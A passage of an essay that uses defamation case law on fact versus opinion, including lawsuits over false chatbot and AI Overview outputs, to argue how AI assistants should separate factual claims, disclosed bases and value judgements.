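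Only six of the eleven judges agreed with this result. One of them, Judge Robert Bork, wrote a separate opinion that three of the other five joined. Bork admitted that the sentence, on its own, was a statement of fact, since other people either hold a low view of Ollman or they don't. He still thought it was protected because Ollman had entered a political fight, where readers expect rough language and discount it.

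### Why five judges disagreed

The dissenters accepted most of Starr's method but thought he had applied it wrongly. Judge Patricia Wald wrote that the remark plainly meant that a decisive plurality of political scientists did not regard Ollman as a good scholar. One could test this by polling members of their association on a scale of one to ten, or by calling prominent scholars to testify. Chief Judge Spottswood Robinson noted that Ollman had offered such evidence, a published survey of 317 political scientists that, he said, ranked him tenth in the field for occupational prestige. Robinson also drew a distinction that Starr's opinion tended to blur. Evans and Novak would have been giving their own judgement if they had said that they didn't think much of Ollman's scholarship, but they had reported that his peers didn't.

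Antonin Scalia, then an appeals judge, called the remark "a classic and cooly crafted libel". He argued that the columnists had deliberately made it harder for readers to discount the remark by attributing it to an expert who was also a liberal, presenting it as the verdict of someone with no political reason to dislike Ollman. Scalia agreed that "no status" was an exaggeration, but thought that this excused only the exaggeration. Calling Smith "the worst carpenter this side of the Mississippi", for example, still does the harm of calling him an incompetent carpenter.

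Judge George MacKinnon, who voted with the majority, objected to the polling proposal with the example of a man whom most political scientists despise, but whom a few on Harvard's appointments committee revere. A poll would settle whether he has status only for people who had already agreed that status means popularity. That is a fair point about a middling reputation, but it is much weaker for a claim that someone has no status at all, because if Ollman described the survey correctly, "no status" was false on almost any measure.

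The dissenters' reasoning is the better guide for an assistant. The setting in *Bresler* changed what "blackmail" meant, but in *Ollman* it left the meaning of "no status" roughly the same (Ollman's colleagues think little of him) and at most made readers less likely to believe it. Only a change of meaning turns a factual claim into something else, so an accusation is still a factual claim even if readers doubt it.

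Assistants often make claims like the one about Ollman, using phrases such as "widely regarded as", "critics consider" and "most experts believe". A sentence with one of these phrases is a verifiable claim about what some group of people thinks, so an assistant needs evidence about that group before writing it, even if the assistant isn't endorsing the group's value judgement.

The vote is also a reason to be cautious about the "reasonable reader". Eleven experienced judges read one short column and split six to five over how an ordinary person would understand one sentence in it. None of their opinions was based on evidence of how actual readers had understood it.

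### What was left after 1990

Ohio's judges used Starr's four factors to protect the column accusing the wrestling coach of perjury, partly because it ran on the sports page under the heading "TD Says". The U.S. Supreme Court let the coach sue anyway, and refused to create a separate constitutional protection for opinion based on such factors.

The Court still kept much of the context inquiry. The justices reaffirmed *Bresler* and *Letter Carriers*, which protect statements that nobody could reasonably interpret as stating actual facts. Applying that to the coach's case, they found that the columnist's language wasn't loose or figurative and that the column's general tenor didn't soften the charge. Context therefore still counts as evidence of what a writer is claiming, but, at least under the federal Constitution, writers can no longer count on the opinion page alone to protect a definite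 accusation that someone could check. The "no status" remark would probably have been harder to defend after that.

### ChatGPT and the radio host

The first American ruling to apply this kind of test to a chatbot's output in detail came from Georgia in May 2025. Tedone (2026) recounts the dispute in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. After several failed attempts, he got a fictitious summary containing an allegation that Mark Walters, a radio host and gun-rights commentator, had been involved in embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI.

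An accusation of embezzlement has a precise meaning and financial records can refute it, so it is plainly a factual claim by Starr's questions about meaning and verifiability, but OpenAI won on context. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Georgia defamation law requires a statement that people could reasonably understand as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Judge Tracie Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output that way.

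The law professor Eric Goldman describes Riehl's unusual position in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots invent things, and had seen several of OpenAI's disclaimers about it. He also knew that the data behind his version of ChatGPT stopped before the foundation's lawsuit began, so it could not have included the complaint. Within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes Cason's order, in which the judge stressed that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it sometimes gives inaccurate information.

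The reasonable-reader ruling was one of three independent grounds for the decision. Cason also ruled against Walters on fault and damages, so he would have lost even if she had thought readers would believe the output.

The ruling is narrower than its headline suggests, because it describes a reader who knew the foundation from the inside and had a specific reason to think the answer was impossible. A neighbour of Walters who typed his name into the same system would have had only the general warning. The warnings made Riehl less ready to believe the claim, as the opinion page was supposed to do for the readers in Ollman, but the words still meant that someone had accused Walters of embezzling money.

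### Would ordinary users discount the answer?

Walters countered that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could produce falsehoods. He was trying to show that the company was at fault, but the marketing also affects how readers take the output, because people learn what to expect from a kind of writing partly from those who publish it. If a company encourages people to look things up with its product, it has less reason to expect them to read the answers as they would a soapbox speech.

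Google's legal and public statements about its AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, are in tension. The legal news service Mealey's, in *Google* (2026), reports that in January the company told a federal judge in Illinois that the Overviews could not have defamed a man. Google argued that ordinary users would not believe the Overviews conveyed facts, because of the disclaimers attached to them. A few months later, after Google lost a case in Munich, a spokesperson said the company invested heavily to ensure that "the vast majority of answers provide accurate information". Both statements could be true, but a user who believes the spokesperson has good reason to read an Overview as fact.

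Google made the argument from disclaimers in Munich too, saying that users know not to trust AI-generated information blindly. Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW that the judges rejected this defence because they considered the Overview a self-contained statement, with nothing in it to indicate that the content was unreliable. They ordered Google to stop spreading the false claims and to pay 80 percent of the costs.

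The layout of the answers also mattered. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* describes responses with a section on the "characteristics of the alleged fraud scheme" and another on "what you can do". Google's system had combined material from several sources under a structure that none of them had. Readers of consumer-protection leaflets will recognise the form, and such leaflets state facts. *Google to challenge German ruling* (Foo, 2026) reported that Google announced in June that it would appeal, so the judgment was not final. Germany and Georgia apply different law, but their disagreement over how readers understand a general warning doesn't depend on legal doctrine.

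American lawsuits may supply evidence that *Ollman* lacked of how actual readers behaved. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed a run of cancelled contracts in late 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had backed out after Google searches led them to believe the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. Wolf River sued Google for defamation in March 2025, in Ramsey County District Court. Its account is an allegation in a complaint, and customers cancel for many reasons. If the company can prove it, though, these customers took the output as fact and gave up their contracts because of it.

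A case in the same federal court that heard Google's argument about disclaimers shows how attributing a claim to a source can undercut a general warning. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, alleges that an AI Overview described him as "serving a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions, according to Wikipedia". According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he says the Wikipedia article contained nothing of the kind. A judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint in October. If Keene is right, a reader who saw the false claim would surely have given more weight to the named source beside it than to a general caution about AI.

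### Starbuck's lawsuit

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has the most developed of the pending American cases. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot falsely said he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol, and later dropped that case. His suit against Google lists 22 outputs from August to October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault, a criminal conviction, abuse of an ex-wife who does not exist, and a part in the same attack. He says he had been complaining to Google since 2023 and had written to its legal department twice in summer 2025 before the first of these outputs appeared. Google has not argued that any of the 22 is true.

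In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused on 24 July 2026 to dismiss the case. Google had relied on *Walters* and on its own warnings to users. The Georgia court in *Walters* ruled after both sides had gathered evidence about who saw which disclaimer. Adams had no such evidence, so she did not know what Google's warnings contained, how prominent they were, or whether the people who asked about Starbuck saw them. Delaware law also requires only that a recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, not that anyone believed it.

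This departs from *Walters* less than it may seem to. According to a January 2025 brief in Gwinnett County Superior Court (2025), the Georgia court had also refused to dismiss Walters's case a year earlier. Adams let Starbuck's case proceed to discovery without holding that reasonable people believe chatbots. In discovery, Starbuck will have to find people who received these outputs. He mentions two, a woman who asked him whether the assault allegations were real and someone who told him they believed he had taken part in the riot.

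Every user of an assistant has to decide which of its sentences to believe, without a trial to test them. One argument in the case raises a similar problem. Starbuck claims that 22 of the chatbot's outputs are inventions, but he relies on another as evidence that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he called a habitual source of falsehoods. Adams replied that at this early stage she only had to ask whether the figure could possibly be right, and it could.

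### Why a general disclaimer doesn't help with this

Suppose an assistant writes twenty factual sentences, one of them invented, above a standing notice that it can make mistakes. Even a reader who takes the notice seriously and knows the exact error rate can only give each sentence a 95 percent chance of being true, which is too low for nineteen of them and far too high for the invented one. To do better, she has to check all twenty, which removes much of the reason for asking. The notice may help the company in court, as it did in Georgia, but it doesn't help her tell which sentence is false.

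The disclaimer that an assistant "can make mistakes" is even less useful for separating fact from opinion, because it warns of factual error. Under the sentence "A $15 minimum wage is fair", it suggests that fairness has a known answer which the assistant might have got wrong. The reader needs to know that the sentence is a value judgement and that other people weigh the considerations differently.

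Starr thought that cautionary words near a statement, such as "in the opinion of management", lead readers to discount what follows. But he conceded that they do little to dilute an accusation of crime, because the factual content is too strong. So a warning works best when it is close to the doubtful claim and specific about the doubt, and even then it can't make an unsupported accusation acceptable. In Riehl's case, a specific fact discredited the summary: the system's data ended before the lawsuit began. If the assistant had opened with that fact and then declined to summarise a document it had never processed, it would have given Riehl a useful answer, and Walters would have had nothing to sue over.

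Newspaper readers know that the front page is for news and the opinion page is for argument, because editors have kept the two apart for generations. An assistant has no such convention. It delivers a date, a forecast, a moral judgement and a joke in the same typeface and tone, often within a paragraph. Its wording therefore has to show what kind of claim each sentence makes, through phrases such as "the record shows", "the studies disagree" or "this depends on how much weight you give to". Designers can add labels or colours, but these are lost when people copy answers into emails and reports.

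### Requests that settle how to speak

Sometimes, though, the user supplies the context that changes how a sentence is read, as context did in *Bresler*. A person who asks for a persuasive essay in favour of a $15 minimum wage knows that the result will be one-sided. The assistant can write "Fairness demands it" without a paragraph for the other side, because neither of them will take the sentence as the assistant's own verdict. Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, exempts persuasive essays and similar work from its honesty rules for sincere statements. It also allows the assistant to add a note that the essay doesn't represent its considered view.

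Scalia's carpenter example limits how far this goes. An assistant asked to advocate may choose its evidence and overstate, but readers of an essay still expect the figures in it to be real. The assistant may lead with studies that found no job losses from a higher minimum wage, but it should not write that economists agree there would be none. That claim is false, and readers may never see the request that produced the essay.

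Fiction gives an assistant more freedom, since nobody takes a character's claims as the author's. A wizard in a story can say the moon is hollow without a correction. There is less freedom when a story includes a real person. Starr cites a case in which a woman sued Penthouse over a piece that had her performing sexual acts on stage at the Miss America pageant. The court protected the magazine because the piece was obviously a complete fantasy. A realistic short story in which a named, living senator takes cash from a named lobbyist is not obviously fantasy, and some readers will wonder whether it happened. An assistant asked for that story could offer an invented senator instead. If the user then asks whether the real senator ever took a bribe, the assistant should answer factually, because the question is no longer part of the fiction.

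Questions asked within a practice are subtler, and the constitution uses tarot as its example. When a user asks what a card means, Claude can explain the meaning without discussing whether tarot predicts anything. "The Tower stands for sudden upheaval" is a true statement about how tarot readers use the card. A reasonable person who asked the question would take it that way, and would not conclude that the assistant expects upheaval. If the user asks whether the cards can foretell the future, Claude should plainly say no.

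The same reasoning covers what a dream means in Freud's theory or what Leo is supposed to be like in astrology. The reasoning becomes doubtful when the person asking is likely to act on the answer. The constitution asks for more care with alternative medicine, mainly because of the possible harm, but the context test suggests that the answer could also be dishonest. Someone who asks which herb practitioners recommend for a lump in the breast probably wants to know what will make the lump go away, even if she phrased it as a question about herbalism. She could easily read "Herbalists recommend red clover" as advice that red clover works, so the assistant should tell her in the same answer that there is no good evidence it treats cancer, and that she should have a doctor examine the lump.

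## Opinions that state the facts they rest on

Readers can judge a harsh opinion better if the speaker says what it is based on. People who hear "My neighbour is a thief" have to imagine what the neighbour did. If the speaker instead says "My neighbour never gave back my ladder, so he's a thief", they know what the accusation rests on, and most will take "thief" as an expression of annoyance about the ladder. Defamation law in several countries treats these two remarks differently, though the reasons vary.

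### One martini at lunch

Under the American version of the rule, section 566 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, people can sue over a statement in the form of an opinion only if it implies "undisclosed defamatory facts" as its basis. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court repeated an illustration in *Myers v. Boston Magazine Co* (1980). Someone who writes only that a man is an alcoholic may well have libelled him. It is different if she writes that she saw him drink a martini at lunch and that he is therefore an alcoholic. The official comment on the section protects such an opinion "no matter how unjustified and unreasonable" it is, provided the facts behind it are not themselves defamatory.

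The second writer has reasoned terribly, but she has shown her readers that her only evidence is one martini. The first writer lets her readers assume that she knows of something much worse, and they can't discount evidence they haven't seen.

Eversole explains that lawyers call the martini kind of opinion "pure" and the other kind "mixed". An opinion also counts as pure if the audience already knows the facts behind it. This helped the magazine in the Massachusetts case about the remedial-speaking joke, because the joke's target, Jimmy Myers, was often on television and viewers could decide for themselves how well he spoke.

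A mixed opinion can harm someone without mentioning the hidden fact. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Implied Undisclosed Facts as Basis for Defamation Claim* describes a woman named Meredith who sued Nestle over remarks that raised concerns about sabotage. She did not allege that Nestle had directly told the warehouse involved that she had sabotaged its products before. The judge still refused to dismiss her claim, because a reasonable listener could infer that Nestle knew of something like a history of sabotage.

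Christie (1977), in *Defamatory Opinions and the Restatement (Second) of Torts*, observes that some evaluative remarks suggest the speaker knows specific facts, while others have only a vague connection with facts, or none. For example, "He's corrupt" makes most people think of money, whereas "He's a fool" could be based on almost anything.

*Demystifying the Law on Opinion*, by the media lawyers Counts and Argentieri, argues that American courts should still ask about undisclosed facts after *Milkovich*. But the Supreme Court warned in that case that even when a speaker states the facts behind an opinion, the opinion can imply a falsehood if those facts are wrong or incomplete.

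### Honest opinion in English law

In England and Wales, section 3 of the Defamation Act 2013, headed *Honest opinion*, gives defendants a defence if they can show three things:

1. The statement was a statement of opinion.
2. It indicated the basis of the opinion, in general or specific terms.
3. An honest person could have held the opinion on the basis of any fact that existed at the time, or of something asserted as fact in an earlier privileged statement, such as a protected report of court proceedings.

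The defence fails if the claimant shows that the defendant did not actually hold the opinion.

According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* (2013), the second condition reflects a test from the UK Supreme Court case *Spiller and another v Joseph and others* (2010), usually called *Joseph v Spiller*. Craig Joseph ran a soul and Motown act called The Gillettes. He took a repeat booking directly from a Leeds restaurant, although his contract required him to go through the agency that had first placed him there. When the agency complained, he replied by email that its contract "holds no water in legal terms". The agency announced on its website that he had broken a contract, misquoted him as dismissing contracts in general, and warned customers that he might not keep to a contract he signed. It didn't say which contract he had broken or how.

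Joseph sued, and the lower courts rejected the agency's defence of fair comment, as the law then called it. They had some support from Lord Nicholls, who had written in a Hong Kong case that a comment should let readers judge for themselves how well founded it was, which readers of the agency's post could not do.

Lord Phillips, for the UK Supreme Court, dropped that requirement. He pointed out that the law had long protected reviews of concerts and football matches, even though readers who were not there cannot assess them. People online also comment on events that few others know about. He required only that a comment indicate, explicitly or by implication and "at least in general terms", the facts behind it. Someone who calls a barrister "a disgrace to his profession" should make clear whether the barrister misleads the court, neglects his papers or wears dirty collars. The ruling restored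 the agency's defence. The agency could rely on the restaurant booking, but not on an earlier hotel booking that Joseph had cancelled, because its post had not mentioned the hotel booking.

The 2013 Act is less strict on this last point. The law firm Nelsons explains in *Defence To Defamation Claim* that, because "any fact" will do, the facts supporting an opinion need no express link to the facts indicated in the statement. The agency might be able to use the hotel booking today.

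The third condition is also easier to meet than it sounds, as the Court of Appeal's *Bridgen v Hancock* (2026) shows. In January 2023 Andrew Bridgen, then a member of Parliament, shared an article about adverse events reported after Covid vaccination. He added that a cardiologist had called this the biggest crime against humanity since the Holocaust. Matt Hancock, a former Health Secretary, tweeted that an unnamed MP had spouted "anti-semitic, anti-vax, anti-scientific conspiracy theories". Bridgen sued over the word "anti-semitic". Lord Justice Warby wrote that an opinion doesn't have to be fair or reasonable on the facts, as long as an honest person could hold it, and quoted an older judgment under which that person may be "irrational, stupid or obstinate". The law firm CMS reports in *Disagreement is not dishonesty* that Hancock won without a trial.

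Courts are much stricter about an opinion that rests on a falsehood. In *Riley v Murray* (2022), which the law firm Wiggin summarises, Murray had tweeted that Riley had publicly said Jeremy Corbyn deserved to be violently attacked, and that this showed Riley was dangerous and stupid. Murray failed to prove that Riley had said it. Murray's opinion rested on nothing else, so she also lost the defence of honest opinion.

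### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg decides whether a country has violated the European Convention on Human Rights, for example by punishing someone for speech the Convention protects. It doesn't try libel claims.

*Lingens v. Austria* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights' leading judgment on opinions, concerned a magazine editor's criticism of the Austrian Chancellor, Bruno Kreisky. In 1975 the Nazi-hunter Simon Wiesenthal revealed that the leader of a smaller Austrian party had served in an SS brigade that massacred civilians. Kreisky defended the man and accused Wiesenthal of "mafia methods". The editor, Peter Michael Lingens, called Kreisky's conduct "immoral" and "undignified", and wrote that in anyone else it would probably count as "the basest opportunism".

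Kreisky brought a private prosecution against Lingens, who had to prove under Austrian law that what he had written was true. The Vienna judges reasoned that people could interpret Kreisky's attitude in different ways, and that Lingens could not show that his interpretation was the only right one. They convicted him on that ground, and he ended up with a fine of 15,000 schillings.

The European Court of Human Rights drew the opposite conclusion. The judges held unanimously that facts can be proved but value judgements cannot, so a law that requires proof of a value judgement is impossible to satisfy and violates freedom of opinion. They also noted that nobody disputed the facts on which Lingens had based his judgement, or his good faith.

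That last remark became more important in *Jerusalem v. Austria* (2001). Susanne Jerusalem, a Vienna city councillor, had said in a debate that "psycho-sects" were totalitarian and showed fascist tendencies, and she named a psychological association as a sect. Austrian judges treated this as a statement of fact and ordered her not to repeat it. They refused to hear her four witnesses or get an expert report. The European Court of Human Rights classed her words as value judgements and again found a violation. But it added that a country may have grounds to restrict even a value judgement if it has no factual basis. Jerusalem had offered press articles and a German court decision, which the European Court thought might have helped to show that her comment was fair. In a 2007 case against France, which Lord Phillips quotes, the court went further and said that a sufficient factual basis "must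 exist".

American law differs from this. An American who calls a man dreadful, without implying anything about what he did, is safe because the insult can't be proved false. A European country may be able to penalise the same insult because it has no factual basis. The martini writer also has less protection in Europe. In a dispute that later reached Strasbourg as *Pfeifer v. Austria* (2007), an article had accused Pfeifer of belonging to a "hunting society" that drove another man to his death. The undisputed facts were that Pfeifer had criticised the man's writing, and that the man had later faced charges and died before his trial. An Austrian court said the accusation was excessive even as a value judgement, because it went far beyond what those facts could support. Under section 566, it would not matter how far the conclusion went beyond the facts.

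The second difference is where the facts have to appear. Section 566 depends on what readers know, so a speaker gains by telling them the basis for the opinion. In Strasbourg, the basis mainly has to exist, and Jerusalem could offer hers in court after the debate. Lord Phillips found the Strasbourg cases no help in deciding whether a comment must identify the facts it rests on.

### What an assistant should take from this

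An assistant should have good evidence for any evaluation it gives, as the Strasbourg judges require, and include that evidence in its answer, as American and English law encourage. It should state the facts plainly, keep them separate from the evaluation, and give the principle that leads from the facts to the verdict, such as "a loan you never repay is theft".

None of the three legal systems requires speakers to state that principle. A columnist's readers can often guess it because they know the columnist, but users know much less about what an assistant values and may mistake its judgment for a neutral one.

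When a user asks whether a politician behaved badly, an assistant can give the facts and name the standards people apply, without choosing one for the user. Giving only the facts would be simpler, but the user wants help thinking about the question, and a list of dates doesn't help much. The Vienna Court of Appeal thought newspapers should mostly give the facts and leave the interpretation to readers. The European Court of Human Rights disagreed because of press freedom, a reason that doesn't obviously extend to an assistant.

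An assistant should be stricter than the law about what counts as an opinion. The explanatory notes to the *Defamation Act 2013* treat an inference of fact as a form of opinion. Lord Phillips had been uneasy about this, because a prejudiced commentator could honestly infer that a man facing a fraud charge is guilty. Whether the man committed fraud is verifiable, even if the speaker presents his guilt as a conclusion, so an assistant should say that prosecutors have charged him and that no court has reached a verdict.

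### "Senator X is corrupt", written three ways

Suppose executives of a casino company gave $40,000 to Senator X's campaign in March, and in May she voted for a tax break the company wanted. Nobody has produced evidence of a deal. A user asks an assistant what to think of her.

*"Senator X is corrupt."*

An American court would probably find that this implies undisclosed facts, most likely a bribe. Senator X could then sue, though as a public official she would have to prove actual malice. In England the defence of honest opinion should fail because the speaker has indicated no basis, unless the affair was so notorious that readers would know what he meant. If it failed, he would have to prove the charge true. English judges used to treat such a "bare comment" much like a statement of fact. Wiggin's *Court of Appeal rules on whether words complained of in libel action* reports that this is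 not a rigid rule and that the outcome depends on how the ordinary reader would understand the words. Even a remark that readers recognise as opinion must still indicate its basis under the Act's second condition. In Strasbourg the result would depend on whether the court classified the remark as a statement of fact or a value judgment. The donation and the vote might be enough to support a moral judgment of her, but they would not prove bribery.

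*"Senator X took $40,000 from casino executives in March and voted for their tax break in May, so she is corrupt."*

This sentence would probably be safe in all three systems. As long as nothing suggests that the speaker knows more, it resembles the martini example, because readers can see how he reached his conclusion. An English court would find that he had indicated his basis and that an honest person, even a prejudiced one, could hold the view. The Strasbourg judges would see a harsh verdict on a politician based on undisputed facts, much as they did in *Lingens*.

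An assistant still shouldn't write it. "Took $40,000" sounds as if she kept the money herself, and "so" makes "corrupt" look like a deduction, when the word could mean two things. It could mean that she sold her vote, which is verifiable, but a donation followed by a vote is weak evidence for it. It could also mean that she should have stayed out of the vote, which depends on an unstated standard.

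*"Senator X's campaign accepted $40,000 from casino executives in March, and in May she voted for a tax break their company wanted. I looked through the campaign filings and press coverage and found no evidence of a deal. If you think legislators shouldn't vote on their donors' business, you may call this corrupt. If you keep that word for bribery, nothing I found supports it."*

This would be at least as safe legally, since it makes no accusation beyond the two facts and makes clear that the assistant knows of nothing worse. It is also more useful to the user because it shows that the disagreement over Senator X is partly about evidence and partly about what legislators owe the public. The sentence about looking through the filings is also a factual claim, so the assistant must actually have looked through them.

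Some cases need less care. If a court had convicted Senator X of taking bribes, an assistant could call her corrupt and mention the conviction, because she would be corrupt by any ordinary standard.

### True facts that mislead

A speaker can base an opinion on accurate facts and still mislead people by leaving others out. In January 2022 the Daily Mirror columnist Brian Reade wrote that James Dyson, the vacuum-cleaner manufacturer, had championed Brexit for the opportunities it would bring British industry "before moving his global head office to Singapore". Reade's lesson for children was "talk the talk, then screw your country". In *Sir James Dyson v MGN Ltd* (2023), the High Court separated fact from opinion much as an assistant should. It treated Dyson's support for Brexit and the later move of the head office as fact, and the claims that he was a hypocrite who had "screwed the country"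 and set a poor moral example as opinion.

Sir James Dyson lost his libel claim against the Mirror's publisher. The Law Gazette reports that the judge thought Reade had been selective but had no duty to choose his facts fairly. According to The Independent's *Sir James Dyson loses libel claim against Mirror publisher at High Court*, the judge said there was very considerable scope for honest comment, "however wounding and unbalanced".

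The judgment contains facts that some of Reade's readers would have wanted. Dyson employed at least 3,700 people in Britain and still did most of his research and design there. His manufacturing had moved to Asia before the referendum, so Brexit did not cause that move. Dyson's own account was also incomplete, because he described the head office move as the relocation of two senior executives, which the judge said significantly understated it.

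An assistant asked whether Dyson was a hypocrite needs to include facts from both accounts. It can choose them by asking whether learning a fact might change the verdict of someone who accepts the stated standard. If Senator X had voted for the same tax break every year for a decade before the donation, many people who suspected her would stop, so an answer that gave only the donation and the vote would be accurate but very misleading.

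### Facts that nobody checks

Lord Phillips accepted that readers often can't check the basis of a comment, and even those who can may not bother. A precise basis may also make people less likely to check, because it looks as though someone already has. If an assistant invents the $40,000, its answer is as false as the bare "Senator X is corrupt" but probably more persuasive.

An assistant should offer a fact as the basis for a judgement only if it has a source for that fact. It should identify the source precisely enough that a user could find it in a minute or two, for example "the campaign's first-quarter filing" rather than "public records". It should still choose its facts as carefully as if no user will check them.

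### Reasons that come after the verdict

An assistant may also give a basis that played little part in how it reached its conclusion. Lord Phillips wrote that under the old English law, a defendant could not rely on a fact that had played no part in forming his opinion. The 2013 Act lets defendants use any fact that existed, but they must still have held the opinion.

It is unclear how that rule would apply to an assistant. The Federalist Society's *When AI Defames* (2025), an essay that discloses a connection with Robby Starbuck's lawyers, argues that AI companies sued in the UK would have to rely on ordinary defences such as truth or honest opinion. No UK court had applied these defences to AI output by May 2025. A court applying the honest opinion defence would have to decide who needs to hold the opinion that Senator X is corrupt. The company's staff have probably never seen the sentence,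 and it is debatable whether the model has opinions. The Act's separate rule for publishers who print someone else's opinion assumes that the author is a person.

A language model generates its explanation of a verdict as more text, so the explanation can be plausible without describing what produced the verdict. The model might call Senator X corrupt because her name often appeared near that word in its training data, then cite the donation and the vote when the user asks why. The user can still judge whether those facts support the verdict, but she can't tell from the explanation whether the assistant would judge another senator the same way. Developers can test this by giving the assistant the same facts about a senator from the other party. If it calls only one of them corrupt, something other than the donation and the vote made the difference.

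## When a verifiable question is still open

Even when a writer discloses every fact behind a conclusion, informed readers may be unable to tell whether it is right. This is common in science, where two experts may accept the same data and disagree about what it shows. American and English judges have often called disputed conclusions like these opinion, even when evidence could in principle prove them false.

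### Two drugs for premature babies

Premature babies often lack enough surfactant, a substance that lines the lungs and helps oxygen pass into the blood, so doctors treat them with surfactant from animals. The company ONY sells one from cattle, Infasurf, and the company Chiesi sells one from pigs, Curosurf. In 2006 Chiesi hired another company to build a database and compare the products. An employee of that company and three doctors who had been consultants for Chiesi published results in the Journal of Perinatology in 2011. They reported that Infasurf "was associated with a 49.6% greater likelihood of death" than Curosurf.

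ONY sued for false advertising, among other things. It objected that the authors had left out how long the babies stayed in hospital, which it said would have shown that the Curosurf babies had a better chance of survival before treatment. It did not allege that anyone had invented data. The authors had disclosed Chiesi's funding and admitted a different weakness, that the gap might well come from dosage, because babies on Curosurf got higher doses on average.

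In *ONY, Inc. v. Cornerstone Therapeutics, Inc.* (2013), Judge Gerard Lynch accepted that evidence can in principle verify or refute most conclusions in a scientific article. He still held that claims about contested hypotheses are "more closely akin to matters of opinion", and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal of ONY's case. He reasoned that scientific conclusions are tentative and that judges are badly placed to settle disputes between experts. Other specialists can assess the conclusions if the authors describe their data and methods accurately, and the journal published letters of rebuttal from ONY's officers. Lynch made an exception for falsified data, because even expert readers could not easily detect the fraud.

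An assistant should separate two claims covered by the ruling. The first is that the study's model produced the 49.6 percent figure from its database, which anyone with the database could check by rerunning the model. The second is that babies died because they received Infasurf rather than Curosurf. ONY objects to this causal claim, which a retrospective study with unequal doses can't establish. An assistant could state the first claim plainly, as a finding of a study that Curosurf's maker paid for. It should present the second as open unless better trials have since settled it.

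### "Not superior" and "not established"

Ten years after the surfactant article, the journal Anesthesiology printed "Liposomal Bupivacaine Is Not Superior to Standard Local Anesthetics" on its cover. Pacira earned nearly all its revenue from this drug, which it sells as Exparel for pain after surgery. One article inside pooled nine randomised trials, and another reviewed 76. A training course for doctors, based on the articles, called the drug "inferior". Pacira sued for trade libel, roughly defamation of a product, alleging that the researchers had cherry-picked trials and combined them badly.

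In *Pacira Biosciences, Inc. v. American Society of Anesthesiologists, Inc.* (2023), the Third Circuit found the statements to be opinion. The judges described "not superior" and "inferior" as loose language, and cited a case about whether Mercedes cars have the best possible paint job. That comparison is weak, because painkiller trials measure pain and a reader of this journal would take "not superior" to refer to those measurements. The judges' stronger argument was that the authors had listed their studies' limitations and were writing for specialists who could assess the work.

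The court also said Pacira had confused verifiability with reliability, which depends on whether the basis for a statement deserves trust. Pacira's complaints about cherry-picking and pooling concerned only reliability. An assistant needs this distinction, but it seems to count against the court's conclusion. Nine trials can be a reliable or unreliable guide to how well Exparel works only if there is a fact about how well it works. Pacira had described a verifiable claim that it said was poorly supported, and open questions often involve such claims.

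In a footnote, the judges allowed that a scientific statement may count as verifiable if there is consensus on the issue. They took this from a case that another appeals court had decided two months earlier. In that case, Conformis sued the insurer Aetna, which had stopped covering customised knee replacements, including Conformis's, and called them "experimental and investigational" because their effectiveness "has not been established". Aetna relied on an older ruling that such statements can't be proved false. The judges in that ruling had called the threshold for proof "a matter of individual taste", since some people would accept a single study and others would want several double-blind ones.

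Judge Bruce Selya (2023), in *Conformis, Inc. v. Aetna, Inc.*, replied that experts may already agree that a treatment works, in which case its effectiveness is objectively verifiable. He let the case continue because Conformis had plausibly alleged such agreement, citing clinical studies, an endorsement from a surgeons' association and coverage by more than 90 percent of commercial insurers.

Selya was right that evidential standards are more than a matter of taste, but consensus doesn't make a claim verifiable. Trials could have shown whether the knee implant helped patients before any surgeon had an opinion about it. Consensus can, however, indicate that the evidence is now available.

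The audience also affects how courts classify these statements. In *Third Circuit follows Second in protecting medical journals against trade libel claims*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2023) observes that courts tend to treat scientific claims as opinion when a speaker gives the details to sophisticated readers, and as fact in ordinary consumer advertising. In *republishing scientific study to prospective customers isn't protected opinion*, Tushnet (2024) describes a company that sent a study to potential customers to promote its devices. The court refused to treat the study as scientific opinion, though it might have if the study had stayed in a journal.

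An assistant makes the same transfer whenever it answers a medical question from the research literature. The neonatologists who read the 49.6 percent figure could look up the doses and judge for themselves, but a parent who asks which surfactant is safer probably can't. If the assistant repeats the figure to that parent without the doses and the funding, it makes a tentative finding sound much more like an advertisement.

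### "Not a jot of evidence"

In one case, English judges called a claim about the state of the evidence a value judgement. In April 2008 the science writer Simon Singh wrote in the Guardian that the British Chiropractic Association claimed its members could help treat children with colic, ear infections and asthma, "even though there is not a jot of evidence". He added that it "happily promotes bogus treatments". The association turned down the newspaper's offer to publish a reply and sued Singh personally.

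The trial judge, Mr Justice Eady, took the passage to mean that the association knew it had no evidence, and ruled that this was a factual allegation Singh would have to prove. Three senior judges in the Court of Appeal disagreed in *British Chiropractic Association v Singh* (2010). They thought "happily" meant something like "blithely", so Singh was accusing the association of carelessness rather than lying. They read "not a jot of evidence" as "no worthwhile or reliable evidence", which they held was a value judgement. They said that making Singh prove it would turn the court into "an Orwellian ministry of truth". The association dropped its claim two weeks later.

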